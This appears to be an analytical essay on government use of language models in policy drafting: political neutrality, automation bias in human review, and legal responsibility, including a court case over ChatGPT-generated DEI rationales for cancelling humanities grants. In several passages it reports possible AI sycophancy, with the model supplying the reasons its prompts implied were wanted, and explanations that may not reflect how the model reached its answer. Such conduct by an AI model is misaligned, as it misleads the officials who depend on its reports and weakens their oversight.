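High scores on this test don't rule out the problem in the flood example. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the rule and still use a 7% discount rate in every cost-benefit analysis. Neither company's test would detect this, because a request for a cost-benefit analysis has no obvious political side. A department could test for it in an afternoon by asking a model for 100 analyses without specifying a discount rate and recording the rates it used.

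### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

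Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May, and the Pentagon followed in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

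The ban on built-in judgments covers only intentional ones, so it wouldn't stop a developer from selling a model that uses a 7% discount rate by default because of its training data. It also seems to allow the prompt about humanities grants, since a user asked for that judgment. The disclosure rules are probably more useful. An agency may ask for a system's standing instructions, where it could find one about discount rates, as well as bias test results and any changes a reseller has made. But these requests are optional. The required minimum is a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to send feedback.

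People can dispute whether the order itself is neutral. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A supporter can fairly reply that an elected government may refuse to buy software that promotes ideas it campaigned against, and that the two principles also prohibit bias towards the right. Still, a vendor that wants to keep its contract will probably look harder for the kind of bias the order names. If a model's advice includes the fact that most homes at risk of flooding belong to poor families, one official may consider this relevant evidence and another may report it as a violation.

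### How neutral a model can be

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because a position halfway between left and right is still a position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces this decades-old argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. In the flood rule, for example, a high discount rate favours builders and a low one favours future residents. If the model declines to choose, the agency may have to shelve the rule for lack of an analysis.

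Trying for neutrality can still make sense because neutrality can be a matter of degree, an idea that Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways of getting closer to it. A model could refuse to choose a rate, give results for every reasonable rate, or choose one and label the choice. It could also give roughly the same answer whatever it knows about the user. The models that changed their answers for a conservative Republican failed this standard, but a developer can measure and reduce that failure.

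Each method has a drawback. A briefing that gives every reasonable view will be long, and may give a weak argument as much space as a strong one. Even a plain fact can influence the reader. If an official asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model's output gives the current share of 30%, the official may take this as a recommendation. Labeling an answer as biased leaves the biased content in place, and the experiments with warnings suggest that many readers would still absorb it.

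The two sides disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, but its test covers how the model answers and doesn't measure who gains from the answer. Although the best models already treat opposing requests almost equally, tuning can't produce a discount rate that favours nobody, so officials need to be able to see which rate the model used.

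### Showing the choice to the person who should make it

An easy way for an official to expose a hidden choice is to give several models the same task. If two use a discount rate of 3% and a third uses 7%, the official will see that the rate matters. Agreement between models is less reassuring, because all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests leaned the same way by default, and many governments may be relying on the same few models.

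Officials can also tell the model to list every number, definition and exclusion it supplied, and to mark those that would reverse the conclusion if changed. For the flood rule, the draft would then show that the benefits exceed the costs at any discount rate below about 4.7%. The minister could decide whether future residents deserve that much weight without learning how discounting works. Unlike a general warning about bias, the list lets the reader change the rate and see what happens, but the experiments on warnings didn't test whether this protects people's judgment any better. The model may also leave something off the list, and it is more likely to omit an option it never considered than a number it used.

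Human advisers have values too. An economist in a finance ministry may use a 7% discount rate because of a belief about future generations, or because a predecessor used it. The usual reply is that a minister can ask the economist to defend the rate and find another adviser if the answer is poor. A model will also explain its answer when asked, but Törnberg and Schimmel caution that these explanations may not match the computation that produced the answer. However, officials can ask a model the same question 50 times, changing only the user's politics or the order of the options, which wouldn't work with an economist who remembers the earlier conversations.

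A department can in principle replace a model easily by switching to another supplier, but it may find it harder to know when a model's behaviour has changed. Anthropic regularly updates the standing instructions in its own Claude app, so the assistant that passed a department's test in March may behave differently in June. Ministers are usually told when their ministry gets a new chief economist, but they may not be told about a change like this.

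## Why human review misses errors

Nearly every government that uses language models for this work promises that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that require this kind of oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to provide it. The paper was written before ChatGPT, when most government algorithms produced a score or a prediction, and a reviewer has far more to check in a 60-page draft regulation.

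Suppose a state agency asks a model to draft safety rules for swimming pools. The statute requires a lifeguard for every 30 swimmers, but the draft requires only one for every 40. The reviewer has to notice that the number might be wrong, have the time and knowledge to check it against the statute, and be free to change it even if the governor's office expects the rules on Friday. Some errors will be missed or left in place at each step. A reviewer who notices 80% of the errors, judges 80% of those correctly and gets 80% of those changed will fix about 51% of them.

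The draft also leaves out hotel pools, which the statute covers. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone follows a machine's wrong suggestion, such as the ratio of one to 40, and an omission error when someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition. The reviewer could find the wrong ratio by comparing each line of the draft with the statute, but the draft has no line about hotels to compare. To find that gap, the reviewer would have to start from the statute and work out what the rules should contain, which is a good part of drafting them.

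### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula gives the number of errors left after review:

errors left = provisions × error rate × share the reviewer misses

If an agency drafts 1,000 provisions with an error rate of 2%, and its reviewers catch half of the errors, 10 remain. If a model lets the agency produce ten times as much text, the number of errors to find rises tenfold. The same staff also have a tenth of the time for each provision, so they will probably miss a larger share of the errors. The table shows the result if this share rises from 50% to 80%.

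| Situation | Provisions | Error rate | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workload | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Ten times the text, with ten times the reviewers | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Ten times the text, with the same reviewers | 10,000 | 2% | 80% | 160 |
| The same, with a model that makes a tenth of the errors | 10,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 16 |

The 80% figure is hypothetical, but evidence supports the direction of the change. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. A very accurate model could therefore make its reviewers less careful.

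Accuracy is still valuable. In the last row, only 20 errors would remain without any review. Whether 16 errors in 10,000 provisions is better than 10 in 1,000 depends on whether the additional 9,000 provisions were needed.

Human drafts need the same calculation. If lawyers made errors in 3% of the original 1,000 provisions and a reviewer caught half, 15 errors would remain, more than the model's 10. Nobody seems to have published comparable error rates for legislation written by people and by current models. The formula also gives a misspelt heading the same weight as a missing lifeguard requirement, and it doesn't count the omission of hotel pools, because no provision was drafted for them.

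### How readily people follow wrong advice

Research on automation bias began with pilots and other operators of complex machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained the bias mainly in terms of attention. Busy people stop checking the automated system and attend to something else. A second review, by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, focused on software that advises doctors and also found that relying on it too much can lead people to adopt wrong judgments.

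*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in real clinical software, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

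Sánchez also describes a small study of omission errors, in which ten readers in the British breast-screening service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. Similarly, someone who would have remembered hotel pools when writing a law from scratch may overlook them when reviewing a draft that never mentions them.

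Automation bias seems to be weaker when professionals do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

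In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the proportion was above 25% only 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

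### Officials who defer selectively

In an experiment on government decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

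This selective pattern did not appear when the two researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations selectively, when the recommendations confirmed their own professional judgment. In the swimming pool example, an official who considers the rules excessive might accept one lifeguard for every 40 swimmers without checking it, but carefully check a ratio of one to 20. Two reviewers with different politics would probably find more errors between them than two who agree.

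### Doctors working with language models

No published experiments seem to have had legislative counsel or rule writers review drafts with known errors. The closest substitutes are trials in which doctors diagnose written cases, because the doctors also have to judge fluent text in a field they know.

In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for its reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

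Training didn't make these doctors immune to the model's errors. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also had no group without AI, and a model that is badly wrong in half of all cases would be unusual.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated test of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped them greatly and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below their unaided level. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. This is worrying for policy work, where an official can look up a lifeguard ratio in a minute but might need days to establish whether a definition of "public pool" will hold up in court.

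People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez reports an experiment in which doctors did about equally badly when the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert. So a department that replaces a consultant with a model that makes the same mistake may be no worse off on that decision, but the model, unlike the consultant, can advise on a thousand other decisions the same week.

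In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. SweetREX probably discourages corrections too, because officials must write the longest explanation when they want to keep a regulation it would delete.

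### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of a good model by overruling it. In one study, more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers attributed this almost entirely to the radiologists giving too little weight to the AI's output.

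Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, and those with access to the model scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why doctors with access to the model scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers.

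*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination was more likely to succeed when the people were better at the task than the AI, and in work that involved creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few can have involved anything like a current language model. If the pattern holds, though, reviewers will add most where they know more than the model. An experienced pool inspector, for example, might know which hotels leave their pools open at night.

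Some ways of pairing people with AI work better than others. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen had 70 clinicians use a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment and then wrote a comparison with theirs. The clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. But clinicians working with the AI were not clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

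Groups of doctors and AI models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of either kind alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out when their answers were combined. Legislation is harder to combine than diagnoses, because voting on each clause of a bill could produce clauses that don't fit together.

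The rate at which officials overrule a model is a poor measure of how well they review its suggestions. If 90 of a model's 100 suggestions are right and an official rejects ten at random, on average nine of the ten errors will remain and nine good suggestions will be lost. In the department's records, the official would still appear to be exercising independent judgment.

### Whether checking leaves any time saved

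A model saves time only if:

prompting + checking + repair < drafting without it

Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to draft the pool rules. Using a model saves an hour and a half if prompting takes half an hour, checking takes three hours and repair takes one. If the draft is badly organised and needs four hours of repair, the total is seven and a half hours, longer than drafting from scratch. This reportedly happens to the House drafting lawyers, who spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them. The aide who wrote the prompt may still believe the model saved time, because someone else did the repairs.

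An impatient manager can always make drafting with a language model save time by cutting the checking from three hours to one. The rules will be ready sooner but contain more errors, so a department should measure both the time spent and the errors missed.

In a 2025 test by the research group METR, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) recounts. Coding tools have improved a lot since, and METR's early findings from 2026 suggest newer models may save more time, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The 2025 result is still a reason to be wary of the government trials that relied on users' own estimates.

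*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but needed more time. A drafting office might accept slower work in exchange for a better major bill, unless someone had promised the legislature that the bill would be ready sooner.

AI can save a lot of work when its output is quick to check. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, Sánchez reports, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A radiologist can check a suspicious spot by looking at it, and checking a cross-reference in a bill is similar. Deciding whether the bill covers the right people is much more like open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes nearly as much thought as reaching one.

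### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers need to know how to draft, and they mostly learn that by drafting. If models write the first versions, experienced lawyers may get out of practice and new ones may never learn which words cause trouble.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced AI, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal. The study compared two short periods without assigning anyone at random, so different patients or a change of season could explain some of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

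There is less evidence on writing and office work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but had learned the least. No one appears to have measured whether legislative drafters get worse at drafting after using language models. The concern is plausible, particularly for trainees, but far from established.

How much drafters learn also depends on how they use the time AI saves. A young lawyer who spends it arguing with an experienced colleague about definitions may learn more than one who spends it copying the format of old bills. An office could track its staff's skills by having them draft a few provisions without AI every year and comparing the results, much as Sánchez suggests testing doctors' unassisted competence.

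### Designing a better review

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see a machine's answer reduces over-reliance. A reviewer can't write a whole regulation first, but could spend 20 minutes listing what the statute requires the rules to cover, which may be the easiest protection against omissions. The list for the swimming pool rules would probably include hotels, making the gap in the draft easy to see.

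Committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect the reviewer. The pathologists committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, and still gave up 38 correct judgments. The order also affects the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, researchers looked back at 58 cases and found that when the AI answered second, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that this happened even though the AI had been told to reason independently. The reviewer should therefore keep their list out of the model's prompt until the model has produced its own.

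A supervisor can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some in the draft. Suppose the supervisor plants ten errors in the pool rules by changing numbers and deleting clauses, and records them so they can be undone. The reviewer finds six of the ten, plus 12 genuine errors. If the reviewer also caught 60% of the genuine errors, there were about 20 of them (12 ÷ 0.6), and about eight are still in the draft. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The method also works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the genuine ones.

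Planting errors may not make people better reviewers. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from showing people a system's failures, training them about automation bias or prompting them to check. It also describes people who missed an error even after looking at the information that would have exposed it. Training seems to have helped in a flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, where participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't.

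In the same simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so requiring extra signatures may not catch more errors. A government paper may pass through a manager, a lawyer and a private office, but if each assumes that somebody else has checked the lifeguard ratio, the later readers add very little.

Checking each provision against its source is more promising, because it makes the reviewer's task easier. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but otherwise they can increase it. A model should therefore put the exact words of the statute next to each provision, so that the reviewer sees the statute's 30 beside the draft's 40. A paragraph explaining why 40 is a sensible ratio would be worse than no explanation. To find omissions, the reviewer also has to take each duty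 in the statute and look for the provision that carries it out.

A second model can help direct the reviewer's attention. In a 2026 trial, 72 physicians assessed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating based on the judgments of three other companies' models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial couldn't separate the effects of the two aids. It is still some of the most directly useful evidence available, because it tested a remedy on professionals using a fairly recent model.

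A second model helps more when it misses different errors from the reviewer. If each misses half of the 20 errors in the original 1,000 provisions, five get past both when their misses are independent, and ten when they miss the same errors. The second model should come from a different developer and shouldn't see the first model's reasoning. A model's approval can also make people careless, so somebody should read a random sample of the provisions that every model approved.

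None of these methods solves the problem of volume. If a proper check takes 15 minutes per provision and a reviewer spends 30 hours a week checking, one person can check 120 provisions a week, and 10,000 would take more than a year and a half. An agency can hire more reviewers, produce less text or decide which provisions need less attention. Giving less attention is reasonable for headings and routine cross-references, but much riskier for penalties, deadlines and definitions of who is covered. Limiting output, which Jordan Ascher also recommends, is safer for those provisions.

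Green would go further and require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. Doing this for every office chatbot would be slow, but it seems reasonable for a tool that will process thousands of regulations or comments. A department that wanted to rely on 19-second reviews of Consult's labels would first have to test how many planted mistakes reviewers catch in that time.

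## Legal responsibility and disclosure

An official who signs a bad draft is responsible for it, whether or not a language model wrote it. A legislator may lose votes over it, and an agency may have to defend the reasoning behind a regulation to a judge, who can strike the regulation down.

### Voters and judges

Legislators seldom have to explain a law in court. An American judge reviewing whether an ordinary statute is constitutional usually upholds it if some legitimate purpose could justify it, even one that no legislator mentioned. The councillors of Porto Alegre passed a water-meter ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In a US state, that alone probably wouldn't be grounds to challenge the law. Judges do look for a discriminatory purpose when somebody alleges one, and a saved prompt could then be evidence, though legislators can often refuse to hand it over. Voters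 can punish a careless legislator only if they find out, and one bad clause rarely decides an election.

Agency staff are not elected, so US law instead requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Courts enforce this duty through arbitrary-and-capricious review. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone.

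Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, list the errors that the *State Farm* court identified. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion or to expertise. The court judges the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend a weak rule later with better ones.

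### A repeal drafted by a model

In a hypothetical example, a maritime agency wants to repeal a rule that requires ferries to carry child-size life jackets. The statute lets the agency consider only passengers' safety. An official gives a model the rule and the public comments and asks it to write a notice repealing the rule. The draft gives three arguments for repeal: that the jackets cost operators $3 million a year, that adult jackets protect children equally well, and that nobody has needed a child's jacket in 20 years.

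The first argument relies on a factor that the statute rules out. The second may rest on a fabricated study. The third contradicts a harbour master's comment describing an evacuation in which 14 children wore the jackets. The draft also omits the option of keeping the rule for ferries that cross open water. The Transportation Department made much the same mistake with airbags.

The agency must also answer significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. The harbour master's letter is clearly one. If the software filed it under "safety concerns" with 900 others, and the agency replied in its final notice only that it takes safety seriously, a court could strike down the repeal, and ferries would then have to carry the jackets again.

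A lawyer could make all these mistakes without a model, and a judge would treat them the same way. Judges can also overlook an error that made no difference, such as an invented citation for a point that nobody disputes. Before publishing, the agency could ask a model to list every factual claim with no source in the record and every comment the notice hasn't answered. The law is fairly clear about bad documents, but much less clear about a good document when no official did the thinking behind it.

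### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

Ascher and Lewis, of Governing for Impact, think an agency that merely approves a model's work is probably breaking the law. DOGE proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each comment. At that rate, a person would review 100,000 comments in about 17 minutes.

Ascher and Lewis base part of their argument on the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". The Supreme Court has read the Act to require agencies to examine the data and explain their decisions. Ascher and Lewis infer that Congress expected agencies to actually reason through a problem. They also cite a federal appeals court's statement that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments.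 A model's summary could be skewed too, and an official who hadn't read any of the comments couldn't tell.

Agencies have long used mathematical models to predict things like pollution. An agency has to explain such a model's assumptions and methods and defend them if someone objects. By the same logic, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model. An appeals court has insisted that responsibility for policy stay with "the agency rather than the computer".

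Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", and Ascher and Lewis suggest that a sycophantic model might be incapable of questioning its prompt. This is their least convincing argument. They know of no case in which anyone has met the courts' test, and the official who signs the rule can still change their mind and ask the model for the best objections.

A defender of these tools can reply that the Act doesn't specify who or what must write the reasons. Agency heads have always signed documents their staff wrote and relied on summaries they didn't check. Courts are also reluctant to question officials about what they were thinking. If the published reasons are sound and answer the comments, how the agency produced them may not matter. The ruling on skewed summaries partly supports this view, since it allows officials to use summaries.

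The two positions disagree most about an extreme case that few people defend. Even DOGE's former general counsel, quoted by Ascher and Lewis, wrote that agencies still need people "to do substantial work" after using AI. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave milder uses for later work.

The answer probably depends on what the model contributed. If it only tidied the sentences in the life jacket notice, there seems to be little reason to make the agency explain its use. If it sorted the comments or estimated the costs, its output is part of the evidence, and the rule for mathematical models fits fairly well. The case for requiring human judgment is strongest if the model chose to repeal the rule, because Congress gave that choice to an official. But a challenger would have to prove that the model made the choice, and the document in the *Federal Register* can be the same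 whether the review took 12 minutes or three weeks.

### The humanities grants case

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal court examined in detail how officials used a chatbot to make decisions about grants rather than a regulation. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025.

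The endowment's staff first rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. In March 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot".

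Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Almost anything can relate "at all" to an undefined term. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that they shared "valuable cultural heritage". It also answered yes for a museum of ornamental metalwork, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Fox put these answers in a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and DOGE used the spreadsheets to decide which grants to cancel.

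Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationales showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the endowment. The signature made it look as if the responsible official had approved the cancellations, but the judge called it "a fig leaf".

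McMahon decided the case on three grounds:

- **Authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the endowment's chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council. It gave DOGE none, and a presidential order couldn't fill the gap.
- **Free speech.** The grants pay for private expression. The government may not cancel them because it dislikes the viewpoint it sees in them, or because it associates them with the previous president.
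- **Equal protection.** DOGE selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. ChatGPT's rationale for a film about the Colfax massacre was that the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, testifying that the film was "focused on a singular race".

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that the government couldn't name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

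She suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because the repeated requests implied that DOGE wanted them. Research on sycophancy makes this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it in this case. The words "at all" might explain most of the odd answers without sycophancy.

The ruling doesn't forbid agencies to use chatbots. Most of it would probably stand if Fox had sorted the grants by hand, since McMahon also condemned his keyword searches. The law firm LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026) reasonably treats the ruling as mainly a decision about DEI. McMahon also didn't decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them, and because the plaintiffs had already won everything those claims could bring. So the ruling doesn't settle Ascher and Lewis's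 question, though it does establish, at least in her court, that officials can't pass responsibility to the software.

An earlier dispute in the case may matter more for regulations. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 the court ordered it to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the ChatGPT prompts. McMahon defined the record as everything the decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly". Under that definition, the record for a regulation could well include a prompt that shaped it, though agencies often try to keep internal drafts out.

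The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and bars it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but doesn't require it to pay the money immediately. According to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026), it wasn't clear the next day whether the government would appeal. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) expected the appeals court to hear the plaintiffs' own appeal, over the endowment's closed offices and programmes, on 29 May.

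A challenge to a regulation that a model had drafted would raise the questions McMahon left open. Such a case could come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to write all of the deregulations. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, includes that report but doesn't identify any of the rules, so a challenger would first have to find out which ones they were.

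### Reasons that come after the answer

Fox told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. When ChatGPT wrote its explanation, the "Yes" was already part of the text it was continuing. The explanation can't have contributed to the answer unless the model had first worked through the question in text that Fox couldn't see.

Asking for the reasoning before the answer helps, because the answer can then depend on it. But the reasoning may still leave out something that affected the result, such as a phrase in the prompt that reveals what the user wants. If the maritime official asks why the model recommended repeal, the reply may be a sensible paragraph about safety, when the main influence could have been that articles about repealing rules in its training data mostly discuss the cost to business.

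The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares this to pretext, where an official gives a lawful reason for a decision made on unlawful grounds. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but its staff might do so anyway. Courts can't read officials' minds, so they check whether the agency followed a proper procedure instead.

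In the article, Arvind Salem doubts that the substitute is good enough for AI. Courts have to tolerate flawed human decision-makers because there is no alternative, but agencies can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath, have legal protection if they report wrongdoing, and can testify. Fox's answers under oath badly damaged the government's case, and no one could have questioned ChatGPT in that way.

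Officials can at least test a model by running it again. The maritime agency could ask for 100 recommendations with the $3 million figure in the prompt and 100 without it. If the model recommended repeal 90 times with the figure and 20 times without it, cost influenced its recommendations, however the model explained them.

The cause of a model's output also matters less if an official has really checked the reasons and would defend them. An agency can adopt a junior lawyer's argument on its merits even if the lawyer had a bad motive for suggesting it. The danger is greatest when the model's explanation is the only reasoning, as it was for the grants that staff had marked "N/A".

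### What suppliers can keep secret

Rerunning the test requires access to the same version of the model, which usually belongs to a company. The Regulatory Review reports that more than half of the agencies in one government audit mainly bought their generative AI instead of building it.

Salem and James Goodwin, his colleague at the Center for Progressive Reform, blame the purchasing rules. They explain in Notice & Comment that agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies must use Part 12 for commercial products wherever they can. It grew out of a 1994 law meant to make government buy more like a business, and it gives the government roughly the same rights as any other customer. The government can ask for more, but the supplier can refuse, so an agency can't normally force a company to reveal its training data, its audit logs or the model's weights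 (the numbers that determine its output).

The White House has issued purchasing guidance under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but it binds agencies and affects suppliers only through their contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a standard clause that would bind suppliers directly. It covered control of data, switching suppliers and ideological neutrality, among other things. Technology companies objected that it was vague and threatened their intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem prefer that agencies negotiate each important contract under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is slower but allows tailored terms on training and audits.

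They go further and argue that an agency generally can't buy a model under Part 12, use it to make rules and still obey the Administrative Procedure Act. This seems too strong. Courts don't ask for a list of everything an agency's economist has read, and disclosing a model's training data would often be just as uninformative. Knowing that a model was trained partly on Reddit wouldn't show whether anything on Reddit affected the life jacket rule.

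A judge would learn much more from the prompt, the output, the changes officials made and the exact version of the model. An agency can keep a record of all of these without the supplier's help if staff use official accounts. SweetREX, for example, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, but outsiders learned how it works from DOGE's slides and reviewer guide, without Google's help. The supplier controls any standing instructions it has added and whether an old version stays available for testing. Access to those instructions and old versions is worth negotiating for, even if the purchase takes longer.

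### Getting hold of the prompts

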